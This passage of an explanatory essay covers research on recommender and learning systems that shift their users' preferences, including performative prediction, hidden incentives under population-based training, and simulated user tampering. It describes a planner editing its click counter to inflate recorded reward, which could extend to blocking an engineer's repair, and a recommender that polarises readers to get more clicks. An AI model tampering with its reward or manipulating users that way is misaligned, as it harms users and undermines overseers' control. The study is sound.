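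A short-sighted update can make a policy worse, rather than just improve it more slowly. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives a small example. One parameter controls the choices in every situation, and the learner gives an action no credit for later rewards. The immediate rewards slightly favour the wrong action, while the later ones heavily favour the other. Even exact updates, with no noise, push the policy towards a total reward of −99, the worst possible, when the opposite policy would get +99.

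Nota and Thomas also prove that updates which drop part of the discounting this way need not be the gradient of any function. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) similarly concludes that such an update captures how the policy changes the value of each state but not how it changes the frequency of the states. It is therefore risky to infer from a myopic learner's effects on its users over a year that it was maximising something over that year, since it may not have been maximising any quantity.

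### Drift that no update favoured

If a bandit observes whether the user is habituated, has learned the click rates and no longer explores, it will show A at every step and get 50 clicks, and the user will never change.

Now hide the user's state. Let one bandit serve a large number of these users at once and choose by the latest click rates across all of them. It shows the current leader 90% of the time and the other item 10% of the time. A leads at the start, so each user sees B at a tenth of the steps, and about 1% of the remaining ordinary users habituate per step. If $h$ is the habituated share, the click rates that the bandit measures are

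$$A:\;0.5-0.2h\qquad\qquad B:\;0.4+0.4h$$

B overtakes A when $h$ passes one sixth, after about 19 steps. The bandit then switches to showing B 90% of the time, users habituate nine times as fast, and by step 100 almost none are ordinary. The average user has given about 66 clicks. (If the bandit averaged over its whole log, the switch would come at about step 39.)

The bandit that can't observe the user's state ends up with 16 more clicks than the bandit that can. Yet no update credited B with a later click. Each update correctly reflected which item the current users preferred. The population term was missing throughout, but exploration slowly changed $d_\theta$, and once enough users had changed, the choice term began to favor B. Researchers use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases where a learner's outputs change its later inputs.

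Letting the bandit see the user's state wouldn't fully prevent this. If that bandit kept exploring B a tenth of the time, it would still habituate about 63% of its users within 100 steps. Cursor's model also learns from users whom its predecessors have already influenced. According to Jain, deploying a new version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the next round of training then starts from whatever state the programmers and their code are in.

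*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in simulation. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards one spot, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The simulated users followed a model of preference change taken from earlier research, so the result shows that a myopic system can shift people's preferences but is weak evidence of how far real ones do.

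### Where retraining settles

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the framework. Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and the model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

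$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest such risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

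In the stable case the minimisation varies the model and holds the data fixed, which is the choice term again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The last part is the prediction's influence on the coin. With squared loss the two solutions are

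$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, retraining from $\theta=0$ moves $\theta$ to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. When $X$ is +1, this stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has $\theta=1/3$. It predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, but its loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the coin is a person deciding whether to watch a video, the optimal model makes that person more predictable, which is what Stuart Russell says social media algorithms do. Ordinary retraining doesn't go that far. The stable model also influences the coin, but retraining doesn't reward it for doing so.

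How far retraining falls short of the best model depends on how strongly the model changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if this influence is weak enough relative to the curvature of a smooth loss, retraining converges to a single stable point. They also show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss isn't too sensitive to changes in the data. If the influence is strong, retraining may oscillate forever. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one. Izzo and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the stable value is exactly twice the optimal one. Their loss function implies that retraining achieves none of the possible improvement over a model with its parameter set to zero.

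The two-item example fits the framework if one deployment means a full run of 100 steps with new users. Showing A to ordinary users is then a stable policy worth 50 clicks, and steering users to B is worth 76. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split a model's performance into *learning* (doing well on the current data) and *steering* (moving the data somewhere more favourable). For an operator who now shows A and is considering showing only B, learning accounts for 40 clicks, since ordinary users click on B at a rate of 0.4, and steering accounts for the other 36. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there are always consistent with the model. An operator who looks only at ordinary users' clicks will keep concluding that A is best.

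The newest result concerns strong influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a platform that predicts watch time and promotes the videos with high predictions, which raises their watch time. Let $f^*(x)$ be the quality of video $x$ and $f_t(x)$ the prediction in round $t$. The average watch time is $\alpha f^*(x)+\beta f_t(x)$, and retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

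$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

With $\beta=2$ and no penalty, each prediction is double the previous one plus some more, so the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of $\delta=4$, the old prediction's influence shrinks to two fifths in every round, and the predictions settle at $\alpha f^*/3$, which is proportional to quality, regardless of where they started.

That reassuring result about feedback loops depends on promotion helping all videos equally. Hardt also shows that the ranking can go wrong when $\beta$ differs between videos. Suppose one video would hold viewers for 10 minutes whether or not the platform promotes it, while another would hold them for 8 minutes without promotion and has $\beta=0.5$. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 10 and 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16. The weaker video ranks higher because it responds more to promotion, even though nobody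 designed the system to look for responsive videos. The basic model also treats quality as fixed, but a recommender that habituates its users changes the signal that retraining is supposed to find.

### Three routes to a changed user

The user in the example can become habituated in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

In *incidental drift*, the system changes people as a by-product of serving them, and later updates adapt to the changed people. This happened with the bandit that couldn't see the user's state. The initial change doesn't have to raise reward. If B had made users tired of the site, so that they clicked on any item only 20% of the time, exploration would still have tired them at the same rate of 1% per step.

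*Selection for the shift* means that training, or an operator, keeps a behaviour because of what it did to users. A long-horizon update does this through the action-values. An *outer loop*, a slower process that keeps or discards whole learners by their results, can do it even when every learner inside it is short-sighted. Suppose an operator shows one group of users only A and another group only B, then keeps the policy that gets more clicks. In a six-step test, A gets 3.00 clicks per user and B gets 2.93. In a seven-step test, B gets 3.51 and A gets 3.50, and B's lead grows as the test gets longer. The policies are the same in every test and only the length differs, which is why researchers speak of an incentive that one training set-up hides and another reveals. More generally, Carroll and colleagues point out that an operator who chooses a recommender is also implicitly choosing what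 states its users will end up in.

*Planning* requires a system to predict the change in the user and choose B because of it. A planner with a correct model of the user shows B from the first step, switches to A only if the user is still ordinary with four or fewer steps left, and gets about 76 clicks. It could do this even if no user had ever habituated before, whereas drift and selection can only build on shifts that have already happened in some user.

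On a real platform, all three could produce the same chart of users' tastes changing over a year. To tell them apart, one would need to know how long the operator's tests run, how far into the future the training objective extends, and whether any part of the system predicts users' future tastes.

### An option that edits the counter

All the clicks so far were real. We can now add a third option, which edits the software that counts clicks. The edit takes 20 steps in a row, during which the user sees nothing and the counter records no clicks. After that, the counter records one click per step, whatever is on the screen.

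A planner that maximises the recorded number edits the counter, because doing so gives 20 × 0 + 80 × 1 = 80, compared with 76 for B. With a horizon of less than about 80 steps, it would have stuck with B, because too few steps would have remained after the edit to make up for the 20 steps at 0.

| System | What it does | Recorded reward over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit that sees the user's state, no exploration | Shows A | 50 |
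| Bandit that doesn't see it, with exploration | Drifts from A to B | about 66 |
| Planner without the edit option | Shows B from the start | about 76 |
| Planner with the edit option | Edits the counter | 80 |

The bandit tries the edit now and then, gets 0, and goes back to A or B. If it picks the edit at random 5% of the time, the chance of picking it for 20 particular steps in a row is about one in $10^{26}$. Even then it would learn little about the edit, because by the time the counter started recording false clicks, the bandit would be showing something else and would credit the clicks to that.

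Only the delay provides this protection. Suppose the edit took a single step and immediately recorded a click each time the bandit chose it. The bandit would probably try it by chance within the first few dozen steps. After one trial, its estimate for the edit would be 1, far above A's 0.5, and it would then choose the edit whenever it wasn't exploring. This would be reward tampering, even though the program has no representation of the counter. The cause would be *gradient pressure*, the tendency of updates to reinforce whatever came before a higher recorded reward. (A bandit's running average isn't literally a gradient, but it has the same effect.) The same bandit would do nothing to stop an engineer from repairing the counter, unless stopping her also immediately raised its recorded reward. To go from tampering to seizure, it would have to value rewards that it hasn't yet received.

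Bandit algorithms follow the recorded reward even when it differs from the true one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), Jun, Li and colleagues studied what happens when an outsider alters the rewards before they reach two standard bandit algorithms. They proved that fairly small alterations are enough to control what the algorithms choose. In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm picked the worse of two options 9,994 times, compared with 6 times when nobody interfered. They give news recommendation as an example, where someone who controls the recorded clicks could decide which articles a particular political group sees. Only the outsider could alter the rewards in these experiments, so they don't show whether a learner would corrupt its own reward channel if it could.

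## Simulations of short-sighted learners

The last section's habituated users and their click rates were invented. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained real learning algorithms in small artificial worlds where a learner could give up some reward now to get easier inputs later. The algorithms counted only immediate reward, so they should not have given any up. Most didn't until the researchers added an outer loop that compared whole learners and copied the better ones.

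The paper introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a learner causes in its own data. On a news site, the change could be in who visits (*covariate shift*) or in what a given reader clicks on (*concept shift*). Krueger and colleagues don't treat such shifts as bad in themselves, since a system that warns drivers of collisions is supposed to change what happens next. A 2019 workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had already made the main claim that *meta-learning*, in which one algorithm tunes or selects other learners, can create a hidden incentive for an online learner to shift its own data.

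### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues define three terms:

- An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would increase the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

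A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict, because its score would rise if they left. If each update considers one prediction at a time, no update gives credit for a reader's departure, and the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares recommenders after a month may reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles put those readers off.

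The causal diagrams discussed earlier can show whether an incentive could be present. They leave out the training algorithm, which determines whether the incentive shows up in the learner's behaviour. A seemingly harmless change to the algorithm can therefore change that behaviour even when the performance measure stays the same.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret. A recommender may leave its users' tastes alone because it has no incentive to change them, because the incentive is hidden, or because the incentive is revealed but the learner is too weak to act on it. Krueger and colleagues dealt with this by making their tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals. They called these *unit tests*, a programming term for small checks on a single piece of software.

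### A worse guess now for an easier target later

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, at every step. Both targets are random with mean zero, so the best prediction is always (0, 0). The second target has variance 1. The first normally has variance $\sigma^2$, but if the learner predicts $\hat y_2 > 0.5$, the first target is exactly 0 at the next step.

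The loss is the squared error. An honest learner has an average loss of $1+\sigma^2$ per step. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second target has a higher average loss on that target, $1+0.25$, but makes no error on the first. The learner therefore has an incentive to distort its guess whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it doesn't find this trick: each update pulls $\hat y_2$ back towards the true mean of 0. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners still followed the same short-sighted updates, and the ranking used only their loss on the last of the $T$ steps. With large populations, the learners often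 failed the test.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the learner itself, one step earlier. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more at the current step than cooperating does, whatever it did at the previous step, but cooperating adds 1 to its reward at the next step. Constant defection earns −1/2 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation counts as a failure here because the designers asked for a learner that ignores the future. A recommender would face a similar choice if showing a slightly less clickable story today made the reader click more tomorrow.

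The policy is a single number that sets the probability $p$ of defecting. The learner adjusts it with REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method described earlier, using a discount factor of 0. The long-run reward per step is $-p/2$, so lowering $p$ would increase it. The short-sighted update raises $p$ instead, because it leaves out how the policy affects the situations the learner meets. Learners trained only this way almost always passed the test by learning to defect.

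Population-based training often made short-sighted learners cooperate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that cooperation required a large enough population and short enough intervals between the outer loop's copying steps. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy cooperators before the inner updates turn them into defectors. Large populations tend to contain more extreme learners. The starting parameters came from a normal distribution, so the most cooperative of 10 learners would typically start out cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%.

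The program in this simulation had only one adjustable number and could not have stored a model of the world, yet it gave up immediate reward for more reward later. Someone who saw only its choices might well call it far-sighted. If some outside process selects among learners, a learner's sacrifice of immediate reward is poor evidence that it plans.

### Why the outer loop favours cooperation

The obvious explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected, because a one-step total can't include any later benefit.

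However, population-based training produced cooperation even with $T=1$, where each comparison covers a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's present policy and its past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it starts from the better row of the table. Ranking learners on present reward alone can therefore favour cooperators.

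The paper sketches a case with five learners and no inner training. All of them cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. After each step, the outer loop copies the best learner over the worst. If we carry the example on, breaking ties in favour of the lower number, it goes like this:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
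| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 (no change) |

Defection wins the first comparison and spreads to one more learner. Then both defectors have to live with their own past defection, and the outer loop replaces them. (Krueger and colleagues describe the case as a cycle that repeats, which would need new defectors to keep appearing. Inner training would supply them.)

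### A short-sighted learner that fails without help from outside

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate in this test is the average immediate reward that followed the action. The learner can't observe its previous action. If both rows of the reward table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would correctly prefer to defect.

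But the learner mostly repeats the same action, because it explores only 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. A learner that usually defects therefore gets mostly −1/2, while one that usually cooperates gets mostly 0. The averages then make cooperation look about as good as defection, even though it is worse at every step. In 3 of the 5 runs in the paper's main text, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The bandit that couldn't observe whether its users were habituated made a related mistake, since it too averaged over situations that its own choices had made common.

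The failure appeared only after special preparation, though. According to the appendix, the researchers gave each learner a made-up memory of a defection that had earned −1/2, and set the starting state as if it had just cooperated. Learners without this preparation always ended up defecting, while 10 of the 30 that had it mostly cooperated. The failure still appeared in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. So a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but these runs give little evidence about how often a deployed system would fail this way.

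This makes myopia a weaker safeguard against reward seizure. An operator who relies on it has to check the learning rule, how the system collects its data, and any process that selects among versions of the system.

### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, in which several learners each run in their own copy of the environment and rotate among the copies at every step. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now and improves the next step for whichever competitor arrives next. Under population-based training, which ranks learners against one another, helping a competitor makes a learner less likely to survive.

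Context swapping returned the results of both unit tests to nearly those of the plain learners. One exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning test, no learner that swapped contexts ended up mostly cooperating.

### A toy news site

The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

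1. A reader arrives. Types with higher *loyalty* to the site turn up more often.
2. A small neural network predicts which type of article she will click on. The site draws the top article at random according to those predictions.
3. She clicks on an article according to her interests.
4. Her type's loyalty rises or falls with its interest in the top article. Its interest in that topic always grows a little.

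Every recommender in this simulation causes drift, because step 4 builds it in. Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop causes more. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. In one condition the outer loop copied the most accurate learners every 10 steps, and in the other the learners trained without it, from the same random seeds.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The outer loop selected for accurate predictions and not directly for clicks, so this resembles Stuart Russell's claim about algorithms that make users more predictable, though only in a simulation.

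In the simulation, a recommender that predicts well shows people more of what they like, which itself builds loyalty and interest. The outer loop may therefore have caused more shift only because it produced better recommenders sooner. To test this, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. Learners from the outer loop had caused less shift than the plain ones when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was higher. The paper concludes that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

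Comparing learners of equal accuracy helps, but drift itself increases accuracy, because a readership of one type is easy to predict. Matching learners on accuracy therefore partly matches them on drift, which is the effect being studied. The result also depends on the settings. It held when the initial mix of readers was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests (ten times faster in the main runs). Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality.

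Context swapping made little difference here to the drift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the site become less alike and a learner that does well on one may do badly on the next.

There may be a further reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the better immediate choice, so nothing favours cooperating once a learner gets no credit for its past cooperation. In the two-item example, by contrast, habituated users click more on B, whoever habituated them.

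Suppose one policy always shows A, another always shows B, and a random draw reassigns every user to one of them at each step. Both policies then get the same mix of users, and 5% of the remaining ordinary users habituate per step. A leads after seven steps, with 3.31 clicks per user to B's 3.19, but B leads after nine, with 4.24 to 4.18. When each policy kept the same users, B took the lead at step seven. With swapping, B is no longer the only policy to benefit from the users it changes, but its lead comes only two steps later because it changes the users that both policies share.

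### What the recommender example supports

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used a YouTube recommender to explain how a learner might stop being myopic. The recommender could show videos that change a viewer's opinions so that she is easier to satisfy later. He said that online learning over many steps might be enough to create this incentive. He also said that population-based training creates it directly, citing Krueger and colleagues.

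The experiments support his claim about population-based training much better than his claim about online learning alone. The plain learners also trained step by step in worlds they could influence, but they passed both unit tests. Q-learning was the only method that failed without an outer loop, and it did so only from a prepared start.

Hubinger also made an argument that doesn't depend on selection. Suppose a model has learned to collect red things and then discovers that other training episodes contain many more of them. He expects it to go after those too, because training never gave it a reason to care only about the present episode. He called this argument hand-wavy. It applies to a model that has a goal and can find out that other episodes exist. He guessed that most systems of the time didn't search internally for ways to reach a goal, and the MSN bandit certainly didn't.

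In *What's the actual evidence that AI marketing tools are …*, a forum user later quoted the YouTube passage and asked for the evidence behind it. One reply pointed to a paper by Krueger and colleagues and one by Carroll and colleagues on preference shifts, both of which use simulated users.

### When the company is the outer loop

A company's product team may do a job similar to that of a meta-learning algorithm. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly divides users between two versions of a system and compares the results. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) describes this as the most crucial part of product development in the internet industry, because it decides which recommender a company uses. Engineers keep the version that does better, build variants of it and test again. Krueger and colleagues didn't simulate such a company, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

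The usual design of the tests makes the analogy closer. *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a recommender system called Aureus, whose testing engine randomly assigns each user to one variant, which supplies all her recommendations for the whole test. This makes the comparison fair, but it is the opposite of context swapping, because each variant keeps the users it has changed. Even if the engineers compared only the last day's clicks, a variant could win because of how it had changed its users in the weeks before.

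A company is probably a much weaker outer loop than population-based training. The algorithm copied the learners' weights repeatedly during a single run, and it needed a large population to produce much cooperation. A company may spend weeks comparing two or three variants. Often it then adopts a design choice, such as a new input or a different weight in the ranking formula, and retrains the model from scratch. A choice between two variants provides at most one bit of selection. Large companies run many tests at once, but most of the variants probably differ in ways that have little to do with changing users.

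*Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (2024) similarly complains that A/B tests reduce everything to highly aggregated statistics and throw away the record of how individual users moved from one state to another. Engineers learn which version won, but the result gives them no direct way to build a better one. This limits how well the company can search for policies that change users. Engineers also can't tell from the result whether the winning version served users better or changed them into people who click more.

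The length of a test can also affect which algorithm wins. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a new algorithm is first tested on a mix of users that the old one produced. The new algorithm may gradually change which users stay, but early results don't include this change, so the test can favour the wrong version. A company could correct the bias by running longer tests or counting long-run retention. Both are sensible ways to avoid driving users away, but they also give more credit to a variant that shifts its users' tastes.

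A company could measure how much this matters by testing the same two variants twice, once with fixed groups and once with users reshuffled every day. If a variant wins only with fixed groups, its lead probably comes from users it changed. In the seven-step version of the two-item example, B wins by about 0.01 clicks per user with fixed groups and loses by 0.12 with reshuffling. But a variant that wins both tests may still win because of changed users, as the nine-step result shows.

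Companies may also automate the loop. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents a "self-evolving agent" that iterates on strategies in industrial A/B tests. If software can propose variants and act on the results, a company can run more rounds than its engineers could by hand, which would bring the loop closer to population-based training. Whether that reveals incentives to change users would depend on what the agent is allowed to vary and how long each test lasts.

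### Outer loops around language models

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by treating users as the outer loop. People publish some of what language models write for them and discard the rest, and developers train later models on web text that includes the published output. Publication therefore acts as a kind of reward, although nobody wrote a reward function.

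The REINFORCE update is $R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the model's answer to the prompt $x$. Suppose the reward $R$ is 1 for an answer that somebody keeps and 0 for one that somebody discards. The discarded answers then contribute nothing to the update, and each kept answer contributes $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the ordinary update for training a model to imitate it. Corrêa and colleagues prove that the two updates point in the same direction.

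The researchers tested the process on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, attempted every task. The researchers used a program to identify the valid solutions, favored shorter plans when a task had several, and trained the next generation on the results. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for two kinds of puzzle and by 401% for the third. Later generations also found longer plans. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

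The experiment shows that selection between deployments can train a model substantially even when each round of training is plain imitation. It doesn't test whether such selection favours models that change their users. A program with fixed standards stood in for the users, and the tasks stayed the same throughout, so no model could have gained by influencing either. Corrêa and colleagues worry that with real users the implicit reward could conflict with a model's safety training, but they didn't measure this.

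*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models directly. It reports no results and raises two difficulties. The original test evaluates a learning *algorithm*, which learns about the rewards through training, whereas someone has to communicate the goal to a finished model in some other way. A language model might also fail the test, by cooperating with its future self, merely because it imitates the far-sighted people in its training data. The proposal suggests using material far from that data, perhaps in an invented language, so that simple imitation couldn't explain a failure.

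## Simulations of recommenders trained for long-term engagement

The learners in the last section were supposed to ignore the future, but some unexpectedly didn't. A long-horizon recommender is meant to count future clicks, so its training directly rewards changing a user when that brings more of them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans trained a recommender of this kind on simulated readers of political news. It learned to show left-wing readers right-wing posts, which made them more partisan, and then to switch to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often.

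### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define *user tampering* as a policy of changing a user's preferences because doing so increases later engagement.

User tampering is *learnable* if the causal diagram of the problem contains the route from posts, through the user's opinions, to later clicks and reward. The recommender never observes these opinions, but Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to explain why they belong in the diagram. Two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. No practical redesign of the records removes the influence of opinions the system can't observe.

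Whether a policy *exploits* user tampering depends on how it compares with the policy that training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. A recommender that shifts its users' politics by accident doesn't exploit tampering, even if the shift is large.

Almost any long-horizon news recommender meets the definition of "learnable". Exploitation is harder to establish, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built their simulation to look for it.

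### Thirty posts for five readers

The simulated site has left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts. A reader sees 30 posts, one at a time, and each click earns the recommender a reward of 1. Readers start with these chances of clicking:

| Reader | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
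| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The centrist never changes. For the other readers, each post from the opposing side multiplies the chance of a click on their own side's posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10. The rule takes its cue from research which found that people can become more polarised after seeing a lot of content from the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click chance at 0.75, because a reader who clicked on everything seemed unrealistic. (An appendix gives the cap as 1.)

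Under this rule, polarising a reader pays. Suppose the recommender knows that it is serving the strong left reader. Thirty left-wing posts bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows $k$ right-wing posts first, and the factor always takes its average value of 1.055, it gets

$$0.1k+(30-k)\times\min(0.4\times1.055^k,\;0.75)$$

This is highest at $k=11$, with about 14.8 clicks. By then, the reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing post has risen from 0.40 to 0.72.

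The real recommender doesn't know which reader it has. It sees only six running totals: how many posts of each sort it has shown, and how many of each sort got a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it by Q-learning, with a table that holds a value for every combination of totals $s$ and next post $a$. There are just under two million combinations of totals. After each post, the program updates one entry,

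$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new totals and $\alpha$ the step size. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999, so a later click counts almost as much as one now.

Suppose the program happens to show a left-wing reader several right-wing posts early in a session. Left-wing posts then do unusually well, which raises the values of the totals that preceded them. Over many sessions, the max term passes this value back one post at a time, until the early right-wing posts also have high values.

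Large commercial systems replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because this form of Q-learning provably converges to the best policy, so if polarising readers increased the reward, training would produce a policy that polarised them. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the incentive exists, but weaker evidence about what a neural network would learn on a live site.

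### What the recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each reader. With left-wing readers it went through three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks indicated what sort of reader this was.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although they got few clicks.
3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a reader who was now keener on them.

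Right-wing readers saw the same pattern with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared with four readers who were not used in training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and almost nothing else.

The middle phase fits the definition of exploitation. The recommender might have shown right-wing posts to learn more about the reader, but if it couldn't change her, it would have had little reason to do this for a quarter of the session after she had already clicked on left-wing posts, which earn four times as much from the strong left reader.

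The centrist is a useful control. She got posts in proportion to her initial tastes, with no polarising phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that the recommender had recognised that it couldn't influence her. A simpler explanation is that polarising posts had never brought more clicks from readers with her click pattern, so the table gave them no extra value.

This program had no model of the reader, and no entry in its table represented an opinion. The sequence looks planned because training selected for recommendations that shifted the reader's opinion. Similar behaviour by a real long-horizon recommender would therefore be weak evidence that it understood its users, let alone its reward channel.

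### A small gain from a captive reader

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a cruder policy that resembles a bandit. It picks posts at random for the first third of the session, then always shows posts from the source with the highest click rate so far. It may polarise a reader slightly by chance, but it has no polarising phase. They plot both policies' rewards and describe the totals as similar.

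A rough calculation from the paper's settings supports this. For the strong left reader, a policy gets about 11.6 clicks if it spends a quarter of the session split evenly between centrist and left-wing posts, a quarter on right-wing posts and half on left-wing posts. A cruder policy that shows ten random posts and then twenty left-wing ones gets about 11.7, though it sometimes settles on the wrong source and then gets fewer.

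Kasirzadeh and Evans find this similarity worrying because training produced the polarising policy each time they repeated it, even though a safer policy did about as well. The similarity is also encouraging, because a site that ruled out the polarising phase would lose few clicks, and a company that compared the two policies in a noisy A/B test might not see a difference.

The gain also depends on the assumption that readers can't leave. If each right-wing post had a 3% chance of making the strong left reader close the app for good, even a recommender that had already identified her would get more clicks by showing her only left-wing posts than by starting with right-wing ones. At 2%, starting with five or six right-wing posts would still get more clicks, but only about 0.3 more.

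Users can also protect themselves without leaving the platform. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that recommendations influence them. Some keep consuming the same amount of recommended content, while others cut down, either steadily or adaptively. In the model, cutting down can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion while still letting users benefit from the platform.

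*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to users connected in a social network. It cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically, and a psychological theory that opinions drift back to a baseline after a temporary change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, readers' opinions never drift back. If real readers' opinions do, the recommender gains less from the polarising phase than it did in the simulation.

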